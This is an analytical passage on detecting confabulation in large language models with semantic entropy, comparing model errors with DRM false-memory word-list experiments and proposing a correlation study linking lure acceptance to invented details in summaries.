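In machine learning, "hallucination" covers almost any false or unsupported output. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each token. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word similarly and adds that the model lacks the knowledge to support an answer.

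The detection method follows from the definition. The software asks a question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a model has lost the part of a conversation about the price of a campsite. Asked for the price ten times, it says £30 four times, £45 three times and £60 three times. H is then 1.57, which flags the answer as doubtful. If the same model says "sleeping bags" all ten times when asked what the campers planned to sleep in, H is 0, so the method doesn't flag the answer even though nobody discussed sleeping bags.

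Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When it compared a wrong answer with a right one, it rated the wrong one as more doubtful 79% of the time on average. They say the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training text, and they exclude these errors from their definition of confabulation.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that the entropy method fails badly on errors that a model repeats consistently. They took trivia and science questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer each one 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. Across four models and two question sets, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Chance is 0.5,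 and a score below that means the method tended to rate the errors as safer than the correct answers. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

A lure rate alone doesn't show whether lure errors belong in this group. The experimenter can predict which word the model will wrongly report, but the model may not report it every time. A lure rate of 20% could mean that the model always accepts a fifth of the lures and never accepts the rest, which gives an H of 0 for every lure. It could also mean that the model accepts each lure on one attempt in five, which gives an H of 0.72 and would count as arbitrary. Gemma 2 9B's average of 20.2% fits either description. An experimenter has to repeat the question about each lure to find out, and should publish the results for each one.

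A second model can catch some of the errors that a model makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. They trained a detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, then added information from a second model that had read the answer. When they trained the detector on one question set and tested it on the other, this addition raised its scores on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

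This would probably work less well for lures. Two models may have learned different mistakes about science, but both will have learned that beds, pillows and dreams go with sleep. If both strongly associate the same missing word with a list, the second model may wrongly accept it too. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by comparing which lures different models accept.

### From word lists to events

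Psychologists have argued since 1996 about how far the word-list results generalise. Therapists and researchers were then in a bitter dispute over adults who reported recovering memories of childhood sexual abuse. Jennifer Freyd and David Gleaves objected to the way Roediger and McDermott had presented their experiments. According to *False Recognition in Women Reporting Recovered Memories of Sexual Abuse*, they argued in part that false memories produced by word lists involve no serious trauma and so may be irrelevant to abuse.

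Roediger and McDermott (1996) replied in *False Perceptions of False Memories* that the critics were contesting "claims that we never made". They also defended calling what the students remembered "events". Hearing a word is an event in the ordinary sense, so the defence is fair, but it leaves open whether the same process can produce a memory of something as complicated as an assault.

Freyd (1996) also pointed out that true recovered memories and false ones are both possible, so general evidence about memory errors cannot settle whether a particular memory is true. Similarly, a user cannot tell from a model's lure rate of 24% whether a particular line of a summary is invented, so someone has to check that line against the original.

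Kathy Pezdek and Shirley Lam returned to the argument in 2007, complaining that few studies published as false-memory research had tried to plant a memory of an entirely new event, the term's original meaning. Critics of list experiments still accepted lists for some purposes. Gleaves himself worked on Smith, Gleaves and colleagues' *Eliciting and Comparing False and Recovered Memories* (2003), which used them to produce both recovered and false memories. Participants saw three critical lists mixed with 18 others, and some then did several tasks that involved only the other 18, to block memory of the critical lists. A model's omissions need a similar check, since a detail missing from its first answer may appear in a later one.

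Caetano and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether false recognition in the laboratory is associated with false memories in real life.

Even moving from lists to single sentences changes the errors people make. Psychologists at the University of Illinois had students study compound words such as "tailspin" and "floodgate", either alone or in sentences, such as one about a fighter plane going into a tailspin. The test included words that recombined parts of studied words, such as "tailgate", and words similar in meaning to a studied word, such as "nosedive". Students who had seen the words alone had more trouble with the recombined words, while those who had read sentences had more trouble with the words similar in meaning.

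The researchers measured how much harder it was to distinguish each kind of lure from studied words than to distinguish unrelated new words from studied words. For recombined words, the difference was 0.43 after lists and 0.17 after sentences, on a scale similar to d′. For words of similar meaning, it was 0.08 after lists and 0.23 after sentences. A third experiment, which used both kinds of lure together, gave the same pattern. The researchers favour the explanation that people reading a sentence remember its meaning but not its wording, while people reading separate words remember more of the words' form.

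The result shows that an error rate measured on one kind of material can't be assumed to hold for another. A summary usually starts from connected prose, where the theme comes from the sentences and the order of events as well as the individual words. The result doesn't show that DRM lists underestimate errors of meaning, because the lists tested, unlike DRM lists, had no common theme.

### Which summary errors a lure could predict

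A good summary leaves things out, so it can't be judged by whether it reproduces the original. Bernecker offers a workable standard in his account of memory. A memory may omit details, but everything it includes must follow from the original. Someone who saw a blue jay in a mulberry tree and later remembers a bird in a tree meets this standard, because the second description follows from the first.

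The same standard separates several kinds of error in a summary of this hypothetical report: "In a trial with 40 adults, the drug shortened colds by one day."

| Line in the summary | Does it follow from the report? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The drug shortened colds in a trial | Yes | None |
| The drug shortens colds | No | Overgeneralisation |
| The drug shortened colds by one week | No | Wrong detail |
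| Half the adults took a placebo | No | Expected addition |

Only the placebo resembles a critical lure. Many drug trials use one, so the rest of the report suggests it, and a model might add it for the same reason that a student adds "sleep". The overgeneralisation drops the limits of a claim, here the 40 adults in a single trial. A model could do this throughout a summary without adding any expected details. No item in a lure test corresponds to this error, because "sleep" is an extra word for the list rather than a broader statement about it.

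The available measurements of summaries mostly count these errors together. Liu and Zhao's count of unsupported notes and Min and Chen's percentages for compaction each cover several kinds of error, so we cannot usefully compare either with a lure rate.

The Minnesota and Syracuse experiments scored models' answers about word lists but did not compare those answers with invented details in the same models' summaries, so they don't show whether a model that accepts more lures also writes less faithful summaries.

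There is some reason to doubt that reporting a missing word is the same thing as confabulating a summary. With a list in view, most of the larger models accepted almost no lures. Yet the agents that Min and Chen studied had the history in view and still added instructions that were absent from the task. Writing a summary involves choosing, rephrasing and often filling in fixed headings, and each of these gives the model a chance to add something. A yes-or-no question about one word involves none of them, so a model could pass the word-list test easily and still write an unreliable summary.

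However, the hybrid models' errors suggest that reporting a missing word and confabulating a summary could be closely related when a system must work from a compressed record. If the record keeps the theme but loses the details, the system could use the same expectations to add a word that wasn't on the list or a sentence that wasn't in the text.

### The correlation that would settle it

An experimenter could settle this by preparing many themes, each as both a word list and a short article. For a wedding, the list would include words such as "rings", "vows" and "bouquet" but not "cake", and the article would never mention a cake. The model would read either the list or the article, then lose access to it and keep only the compressed record that the system normally makes. It would then answer questions about the list or summarize the article, with a separate conversation for each test.

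For each theme, the experimenter would calculate the lure effect on the list and an addition effect in the summary:

addition effect = rate of mentioning the cake after reading the article − rate after reading no article about the wedding

In the condition with no article, the model could write a short account of what such an article would probably contain. If the list test measures the tendency to add expected details to summaries, themes with a large lure effect should also have a large addition effect.

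The experimenter should score expected additions, overgeneralisations and wrong details separately. If reporting the missing word correlates with every kind of summary error, that might only mean that some themes are harder to compress than others. A correlation with expected additions alone would be much better evidence of a common cause.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, the experimenter needs about 85 themes, and for one of .20 about 194. Each theme also needs many repetitions, because noisy measurements hide a real relationship:

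observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the list score × reliability of the summary score)

Reliability here is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. If the true correlation is .60 and both measures have a reliability of .50, the expected observed correlation is only .30. A weak correlation from a few runs per theme would therefore prove little.

Comparing models instead of themes looks simpler, but it can mislead. More capable models may do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. Suppose lure effects and summary errors correlate at .50 across models, and each correlates at −.70 with general ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

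(.50 − .70 × .70) / (1 − .70²) = .01 / .51 ≈ .02

Almost none of the relationship remains. The experimenter would also need 85 different models to detect a correlation of .30, and many of the available models are closely related and trained by the same few companies.

If a well-measured correlation across themes were near zero, a low lure rate would be no reason to trust a model's summaries, and testers would have to score the summaries directly. If the correlation were high for expected additions and low for the other errors, testers could use the word-list test to check quickly for additions like the cake or the placebo. The test would still miss the change from "shortened colds in a trial with 40 adults" to "shortens colds".
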